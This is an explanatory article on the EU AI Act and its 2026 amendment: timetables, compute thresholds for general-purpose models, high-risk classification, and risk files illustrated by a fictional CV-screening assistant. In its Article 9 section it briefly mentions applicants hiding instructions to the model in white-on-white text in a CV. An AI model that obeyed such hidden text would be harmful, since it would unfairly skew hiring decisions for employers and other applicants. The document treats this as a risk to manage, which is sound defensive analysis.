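# The EU AI Act and bias and safety audits of generative AI before release

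## What the Act regulates, whom it binds and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, enacted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its method comes from European product safety law. Before offering a product in the EU, a company must meet a set of requirements and hold evidence that it has done so. How much it must do depends on what the product is for and, for the large models behind chatbots and image generators, on how capable the model is. The Act bans a few practices and places almost no requirements on many everyday AI products.

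"Audit" has no fixed meaning in this field. It can cover any structured check of a model or product against stated criteria, by the company that made it or by an outsider. The Act requires particular assessments of particular products rather than audits in that general sense, so the requirements depend largely on which of the Act's categories a product belongs to and who is responsible for it.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

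The Act treats models and systems separately. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products (amended text reprinted by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most large generative models fit this definition. An AI system is a working product that runs on a machine with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot service, for example, is a system, and the language model inside it is one component, alongside the interface, the company's standing instructions to the model, the input and output filters, and any databases it can consult.

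Testing a model is not the same as testing the system built on it. A filter in the system can stop an output that the model alone would have produced, and a badly written instruction can bring out a fault that the model's own tests did not show. Still, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of answers to member states, notes that the underlying model often drives a system's safety, bias and robustness.

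Responsibility follows the same division. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it, a second uses that model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool. The first company is the provider of a general-purpose model. The second is the provider of an AI system and, because the system contains a model, also what the Act calls a downstream provider. The employer is the deployer. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system. In the hiring example, the second company must show that the tool is fit for hiring, although the first chose the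 model's training data, and this separation causes problems for almost every kind of evidence an audit can produce.

The Act covers anyone who releases a model or system in the EU, wherever they have their offices. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

"Release" here means either of two legal events. Placing on the market means first making a model or system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting into service means supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff therefore releases it when they start using it, even if the bank never sells it.

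Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before release, except for tests under real-world conditions. A provider may therefore experiment largely as it likes in its own laboratory, but once the relevant rules apply, it may not release a high-risk system without having tested it. Where research ends is less clear. The European Commission acknowledged that it had received many questions about the research exemptions and promised guidelines instead of new wording. The Act also exempts systems for purely military, defence or national security use. Systems under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless they are high-risk or come under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

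### What the Act asks of each class

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three obligations for every provider of a general-purpose model: draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

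The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. This is its term for large-scale harm, including harm to public health, security or fundamental rights, that stems from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. A model falls into this class mainly because of the amount of computing power used to train it. Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

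High-risk systems face the strictest and most detailed requirements. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider names in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Others are high-risk because they have a safety role in a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern its data, document it, inform deployers, allow for human oversight and make it robust. Before release, the system must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether it meets these requirements. In some cases a notified body,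 an officially designated outside organisation, takes part in the assessment.

No article of the Act requires a "bias audit". The closest requirement is in Article 10, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against the biases they find. Article 9 also requires them to test the system itself before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance, but it does not specify a fairness metric. The Commission's list of duties for general-purpose models does not mention bias. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the article states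 that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

### The timetable

The Act's duties start in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for products already on sale, from *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | What begins | Date before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans | Same |
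| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; transparency rules, including the marking of AI output by new systems | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by systems released before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
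| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same |

The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied early because companies were developing and adopting the models so quickly, as Radel-Cormann (2025) noted in *Early application of the AI Act*. The duties bound providers from the start, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year, which has now ended.

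High-risk systems are in the opposite position, because no system counts as high-risk in law until the classification rules in Article 6 apply, as the European Commission explained to member states in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). The amendment postponed those rules along with the rest, so in December 2026 the maker of a hiring tool has no high-risk duties yet and a year to prepare for them.

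### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline it removed.

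Parliament and the Council wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they acted because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The standards matter because the Act's own wording is broad. Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and Article 9 requires "appropriate" thresholds, but neither article gives a number. A harmonised standard specifies such terms, and once it is cited in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Europe's standards bodies had not delivered the standards in time, and many governments were late too. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the market, but almost a year later the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had a final entry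 on the Commission's list of national contact points. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk classification, and published a draft on 19 May.

The European Commission reminded member states that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them, which weakens the case for delay on that ground. The remaining arguments are cost and legal certainty, and the evidence on cost is thin. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reported a Commission estimate that later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It also reported that the Commission had carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered its changes technical, and that not everyone it consulted accepted this. Several business representatives had asked for a new timetable, while campaign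 groups and citizens disputed the need for one. A better argument for delay is that the supervisory authorities are late, since a rule that nobody supervises protects few people, although the governments citing this problem had caused it.

The Commission originally proposed movable start dates. The rules for Annex III uses would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and those for regulated products twelve months after, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council dropped this mechanism and made the two final dates the fixed start dates, so providers know when the rules will apply and the rules can no longer start early. Under both versions, the rules apply by those dates even if the standards are not ready. The Commission has said it will issue guidelines to cover any gap.

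### Systems already on the market

The Act treats products already on sale when a rule begins differently depending on their type. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have two years to comply. Providers of generative systems released before August 2026 had four months to start marking their output. Providers of high-risk systems released before the start date have no deadline, because under Article 111(2) the Act applies to those systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

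According to the preamble, the relevant date is the day the provider released the first unit of a given type and model. If a company sells one licence for its hiring tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the same tool to new employers for years, with no further certification, as long as the design stays the same. The Act's bans apply whatever the release date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and components of the EU's own large-scale databases, such as the Visa Information System, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in place before August 2027.

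A recital of the 2024 Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates a "significant" change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change which the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and which affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to a system released before the start date, because the system need never have gone through a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes its provider planned. The preamble also refers to individual units, which suits a scanner better than an online service whose provider may replace the underlying model twice in a year. Such a replacement looks like a significant change, but the text is unclear on this.

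Long before the amendment, the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The AI Act*, called the gap a "temporal loophole". It contrasted the gap with the treatment of general-purpose models, all of which must eventually comply, and with ordinary product safety law, which sets a date after which non-compliant goods must leave the market. The amendment widened the gap by moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

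Critics said during the negotiations that this would reward early release. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who saw an incentive to release the riskiest systems first because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected some companies to rush out risky products to avoid compliance costs.

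The 2024 recital, which predates this dispute, justifies the exemption by legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and the wish not to disrupt the market or interrupt the use of existing systems. In its answers to member states in December 2025, the Commission defended the delay by saying that the old timetable had not allowed enough time for implementation, but it did not address early release. Neither set of reasons meets the objection. The need for time to adapt justifies a grace period, which providers of general-purpose models received, but not a permanent exemption.

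It is unclear how many companies will act on the incentive. The critics described a motive but named no provider that had brought a release forward. To keep the exemption, a provider must also leave the design largely unchanged while competitors move to newer models. That would be a serious drawback for a general chatbot product but a minor one for a narrow tool that a company builds once and sells for a decade. Hogan Lovells thought it arguable that most high-risk systems are of the second kind.

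## Which duties a given generative model falls under

A provider can work out most of its duties by asking whether its model is general-purpose, whether the model carries systemic risk, and whether the product built on it is high-risk. The duties are cumulative, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own model may have all three kinds. The high-risk question is usually the hardest to settle.

### Is the model general-purpose?

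Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at many tasks, and a provider can measure neither directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicator. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video.

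The Commission chose 10²³ because that is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data. A recital of the Act treats models of that size as general. For many language models a provider can estimate the training compute C with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. One of the Commission's unnamed reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over the threshold. A provider can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that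 speed achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission is the only enforcer for general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

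In the Commission's view, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run starts. A provider that fine-tunes its model every month therefore has to keep one set of documentation up to date rather than write a new set for each version.

A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to draw up the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A licence that forbids commercial use, or that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify for the exemption.

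### Does the model carry systemic risk?

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation include capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the guidelines.

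For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Training would take about 65 days on a cluster of 16,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

For models near the threshold, it matters which compute is counted. The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data that the provider then discards. It excludes safety evaluations and exploratory research. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, it also excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its compute total, in which case the Commission would have to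 rely on designation.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it meets the threshold or learns that it will. Companies allocate computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive months before there is a finished model to test. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

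The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception. A model with dangerous capabilities and good filters stays in the class, though the filters count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

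This procedure will probably matter more over time. The legal test compares a model with the "most advanced models", which keep improving, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A model can therefore pass the threshold and still be far behind the leaders. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on a report of an internal note, says the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year. The figure does not appear to have changed since.

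### Is the product high-risk?

Article 6 has two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws in Annex I and must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Act will not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission will instead add requirements for AI in machines through delegated acts.

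More generative products will count as high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas, and only the uses named within each area count. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of the national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with this and contain many worked examples.

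Article 6(3) can still exempt a system with an Annex III use from high-risk classification if the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exception in Article 6(3) | Example inside it | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership number against the official register | Scoring documents or marking them "useful" or "less useful" |
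| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Searching anonymised past hiring decisions for bias | The same kind of search, if it also evaluates the recruiters personally |
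| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions that apply | Recommending an outcome in the case |

It is a little unclear how these conditions relate to the actual risk. The European Commission rejects any separate assessment of whether a system is dangerous, so a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, in light of the article's opening words, which require that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A borderline case is likely to depend on whether the system has such influence. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

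A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exceptions. The Act takes the term from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting which people will do a job well is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily. The exceptions are meant for systems that leave the substance of a decision to somebody else, and a system that evaluates people supplies part of that substance. The rule applies no matter whose data is processed, so a tool that checks past hiring decisions for consistency loses its exemption if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

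A provider cannot avoid its duties by dividing a system into harmless parts. If several modules together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

A provider that relies on an exception must write down why the use is in Annex III, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendment is expected to simplify registration, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A supervisory authority that disagrees can reclassify the system and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

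### Products offered for every purpose

General chatbots fit this scheme badly because it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and providers typically offer chatbots for almost anything. The Commission addresses this problem in paragraph 12 of its draft, which may be the draft's most important passage for generative AI.

Under paragraph 12, the European Commission would consider all of a provider's material together: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what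 the system can do. Reading and comparing CVs is clearly such a use for a current chatbot.

If a provider forbids high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its examples or product positioning, the Commission would still count the system as high-risk. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

The Act supports the rule about disclaimers. Sales material counts towards the intended purpose under Article 3(12), so a company whose website shows a recruiter ranking applicants with its chatbot has specified that use, even if its terms exclude it. The rule about silence is easier to dispute, because a provider that never mentions hiring has not obviously specified it. In paragraph 12 the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose is, yet two paragraphs earlier it separates that purpose from "reasonably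 foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. The Commission could reply that "suitable for any task" specifies hiring along with everything else. That seems right for a product advertised without limits, but less so for one whose description is merely vague.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), published while the consultation was still open, describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm points out that many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III.

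The paragraph is still a proposal. The Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but supervisory authorities will probably start from them. A chatbot provider therefore has until December 2027 either to exclude the Annex III uses consistently or to prepare for the high-risk requirements, which are hard to meet for a product with no definite use.

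### Taking over the provider's duties

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under Article 25(1), this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
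- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing the purpose matters most for chatbots, and it works together with paragraph 12. Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. If the chatbot's provider had consistently excluded hiring, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the provider had not excluded it, the chatbot was high-risk from the start and the duties stay with its provider. Who has to supply the evidence would therefore depend largely on how the chatbot's provider words its own material. An employer that took on the duties would have to produce risk files and test results for a system it did not design and whose underlying model it cannot inspect.

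It is unclear how much an employer must do before it has "modified" the purpose. Its use could range from configuring a permanent screening tool to a single manager pasting twenty CVs into a chat window. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will have to specify how much is enough.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as the indicator, and treats the company as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

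Suppose a firm fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model described above on 100,000 old job applications of 2,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. The model then trains on 6 × 10⁸ tokens in total.

- Original training: 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- One-third threshold: 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The fine-tuning reaches about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the test depends only on the number of tokens. The firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion applications of this length, to become the provider of a new model.

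Often the firm will neither know nor be able to estimate how much compute the original model took. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. These figures are normally stricter than the true limit, because the original model will usually have used more compute than the threshold for its class. Even so, the firm in the example would use less than one two-thousandth of the compute allowed.

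The Commission says that few modifications currently pass this test and describes it as forward-looking. A company whose modification passes has to document only that modification and the data used for it, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to carry systemic risk too, and the company has to notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

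The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the modification affects bias. Fine-tuning on a few thousand skewed hiring decisions might change which applicants a model prefers while using a negligible amount of compute. The Act addresses this by regulating the product built on the model. A firm that builds a hiring tool on the tuned model is the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used, and as provider it must examine its data and test the tool.

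### Research and testing before release

These duties are not meant to burden pure research. Article 2(8) generally exempts work before release, and Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

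Read literally, these provisions mean that the Act does not apply to a general-purpose model before its release, so a developer could train and test even the most capable model without notifying anyone. In the European Commission's view, however, some duties apply during the development of a model that the company intends to release. It points to the duty to notify when a developer knows that a model "will meet" the compute threshold, the duty to document training and testing, and Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's development. It expects talks with the developers of such models to begin early in development.

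The Commission has the better argument on notification, because a duty to report that a model will meet a threshold would make little sense if it began only at release. Its argument is weaker for models that developers do not plan to release, because the Commission ties the early duties to an intention to place the model on the market. This gap could matter because companies can keep their strongest models for internal use.

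The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret "placing on the market" broadly, including internal use of a model if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Under a recital of the Act, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service can exclude purely internal use only if the model carries no systemic risk. On this reading, a developer that puts a frontier model to work inside the company has placed it on the market, even without a public release, unless it is still only testing the model.

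The exclusion causes less trouble for high-risk systems, because the requirements apply only from release. But most of the evidence a provider must hold at release comes from tests it ran during the exempt period, and a provider that kept no records of those tests may have to repeat them.

### Three cases

**A frontier model sold through an API.** The company developed the 400-billion-parameter model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The company places the model on the market when it first offers this access in the EU. Because training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk. The company must therefore notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 as well as the basic ones. Article 6 does not apply to the model by itself, because only systems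 can be high-risk.

A developer that sells its model only outside the EU can still fall under these duties. If a customer builds the model into a product and releases that product in the EU, the Commission regards the model as released there too, with the developer as its provider. The developer can prevent this by clearly ruling out use in the EU, but then a customer that still releases the product there becomes the model's provider.

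The same company also offers the model to the public as a general chatbot. It keeps all its duties for the model and takes on those for a system, including transparency duties that already apply. If the company advertises the chatbot for every kind of office work and shows it summarising job interviews and comparing candidates, paragraph 12 of the draft would make it high-risk. If the company consistently excludes hiring and the other Annex III uses, in its advertising as well as its terms, the chatbot is not high-risk, and a customer who repurposes it for one of those uses takes on the high-risk duties.

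**A CV-screening assistant.** A small software firm builds an assistant for recruiters on the first company's model. For each application, the assistant sends the model the CV, the job description and the firm's standing instructions through the API. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. The assistant ranks the applicants by score, and a recruiter decides whom to invite.

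The firm is the provider of the assistant, which is high-risk, but not of the model, even if it fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old applications as in the calculation above. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as a standard example of a high-risk system. The Commission's draft guidelines describe an almost identical tool, which ranks candidates and lets recruiters override it, and classify it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the recruiters' decision.

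The assistant is not exempt as a tool that only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, because a score for an individual applicant is itself an assessment, and because scoring people's suitability from their personal data is profiling. A tool that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database would be exempt, but the firm gains nothing by selling that function and the ranking as separate modules that work together.

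If the firm sold a similar tool to job seekers to help them adapt their CVs to a vacancy, the tool would fall outside this part of Annex III, even with the same model and much of the same text, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its output.

A staffing agency that resells the screening assistant under its own brand becomes a provider under Article 25(1), even though it wrote none of the software.

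## Risk files and technical documentation

A provider's records are usually the first evidence that an authority or an outside assessor sees. The provider of a high-risk system must keep a risk file, a technical file on the product and a written account of its internal procedures. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep a file for the authorities, give information about the model to the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training content. The duties for models already apply, but those for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

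### Managing risks under Article 9

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and to document how it does so. *Article 9*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out four steps, which the provider must regularly review and update.

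The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. For example, a CV-screening assistant might underrate good applicants from one group or justify a score by citing a qualification the applicant does not have.

It then estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a recruiter might reject everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs, or an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page.

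The third step is to evaluate any other risks found in data on the system's use after release. Those data do not exist before release, so the provider has to base the first version of the risk file on tests, experience with similar products and its own ideas about what could go wrong.

Finally, the provider adopts measures against the risks in the order set by Article 9. It must first eliminate or reduce each risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, and cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate. It must also inform deployers and, if necessary, train them.

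The article is slightly inconsistent about whether a provider must reduce the risks of misuse or only estimate them. The stronger reading is that it must reduce them, because a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks it has "identified and evaluated" in the whole process, and the Act's rules on human oversight also cover foreseeable misuse. The weaker reading relies on the article linking the measures to the risks found in the first step, which covers only intended use.

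After taking these measures, the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act does not define "acceptable", and the provider making the judgement also wants to sell the product. The people who would bear the risk, such as job applicants, have no formal part in the decision.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider's risk file therefore doesn't cover discrimination by a recruiter who ignores the assistant's ranking. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter for a hiring tool that employers use to select apprentices. Article 9 also sets the rules for testing before release, and these tests produce many of the figures in a risk file.

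### A risk entry for the CV-screening assistant

The Act does not prescribe a format for recording individual risks. The small software firm from the earlier example might record one as follows. The details and figures are fictional.

| Part of the entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant gives lower scores to applicants with a gap in their employment, for example because of parental leave or illness. |
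| Possible harm | Qualified applicants lose the chance of an interview. Women and people with health problems are more likely to have such gaps, so the effect may be unlawful discrimination. |
| Estimate for intended use | The firm took 400 CVs that ranked in the top ten for a vacancy and added an 18-month gap to each. 48 of them (12%) fell out of the top ten. A recruiter who reads further down the list can still find these applicants. |
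| Estimate for foreseeable misuse | A recruiter opens only the top ten CVs. All 48 applicants lose their chance. |
| Design measure | The assistant removes employment dates before it sends a CV to the model, and gives the length of experience in each job instead. |
| Control | The recruiter's screen includes a random selection of lower-ranked applicants. The assistant has no automatic cut-off. |
| Information for employers | The instructions describe the remaining effect and warn against reading only the top of the list. |
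| Remaining risk | In a repeat of the test, 4 of the 400 CVs (1%) fell out of the top ten. The firm had set a limit of 3% before testing. The head of product accepts the risk, with date and signature. |
| Next review | When the model supplier changes the model, when an employer reports a problem, or after six months at the latest. |

The firm chose the 3% limit itself, and an authority might find it too generous. But an entry that states a figure is much easier to challenge than one that only calls the risk "low".

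The design measure may also make the scores less accurate, because without dates the model cannot distinguish recent experience from experience that is twenty years old. Article 9 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, and a good entry would record this trade-off too.

### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements and must be clear enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine points:

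1. a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, user interface and instructions;
2. a detailed account of its design, development, data, testing and cybersecurity;
3. its capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and the means of human oversight;
4. an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system;
5. the risk management system under Article 9;
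6. changes over the system's life;
7. the harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead;
8. a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally declares that the system complies;
9. the plan for monitoring the system after release.

The second point, by far the longest, requires the provider to explain its main design choices, what the system optimises for and which trade-offs the provider made to comply with the Act. The provider must also include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The metrics must cover "potentially discriminatory impacts". The Act does not name a fairness metric, so the provider has to choose at least one way of measuring discrimination and, under the fourth point, explain why it is suitable.

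This point is also the hardest to complete for a product built on another company's model. The screening firm can describe the source and cleaning of the 100,000 old applications it used for fine-tuning, but it cannot do the same for the trillions of tokens in the original training data. Annex IV partly accounts for this. It requires the provider to explain how it used, integrated or modified third-party pre-trained systems, and it requires data descriptions only "where relevant".

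The file must also describe any changes the provider has planned and how the system will stay compliant after them. This could be useful for generative products, whose underlying models change often, because a planned change does not count as a substantial modification.

Smaller companies may provide the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-cap enterprises, a category just above small and medium-sized ones.

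### The quality management system

Unlike the technical file, which describes a product, the quality management system in Article 17 describes how the company works, through written policies, procedures and instructions on at least 13 subjects. In the text reprinted by Osborne Clarke, these include design control, the timing and frequency of tests, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

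These procedures make the technical file easier to check. A consultant could write a plausible risk file in a week, shortly before release. But if the company's procedures require a review after every model update, an assessor can compare the review records with the dates of the updates. Missing reviews would suggest that the company did not follow its procedures.

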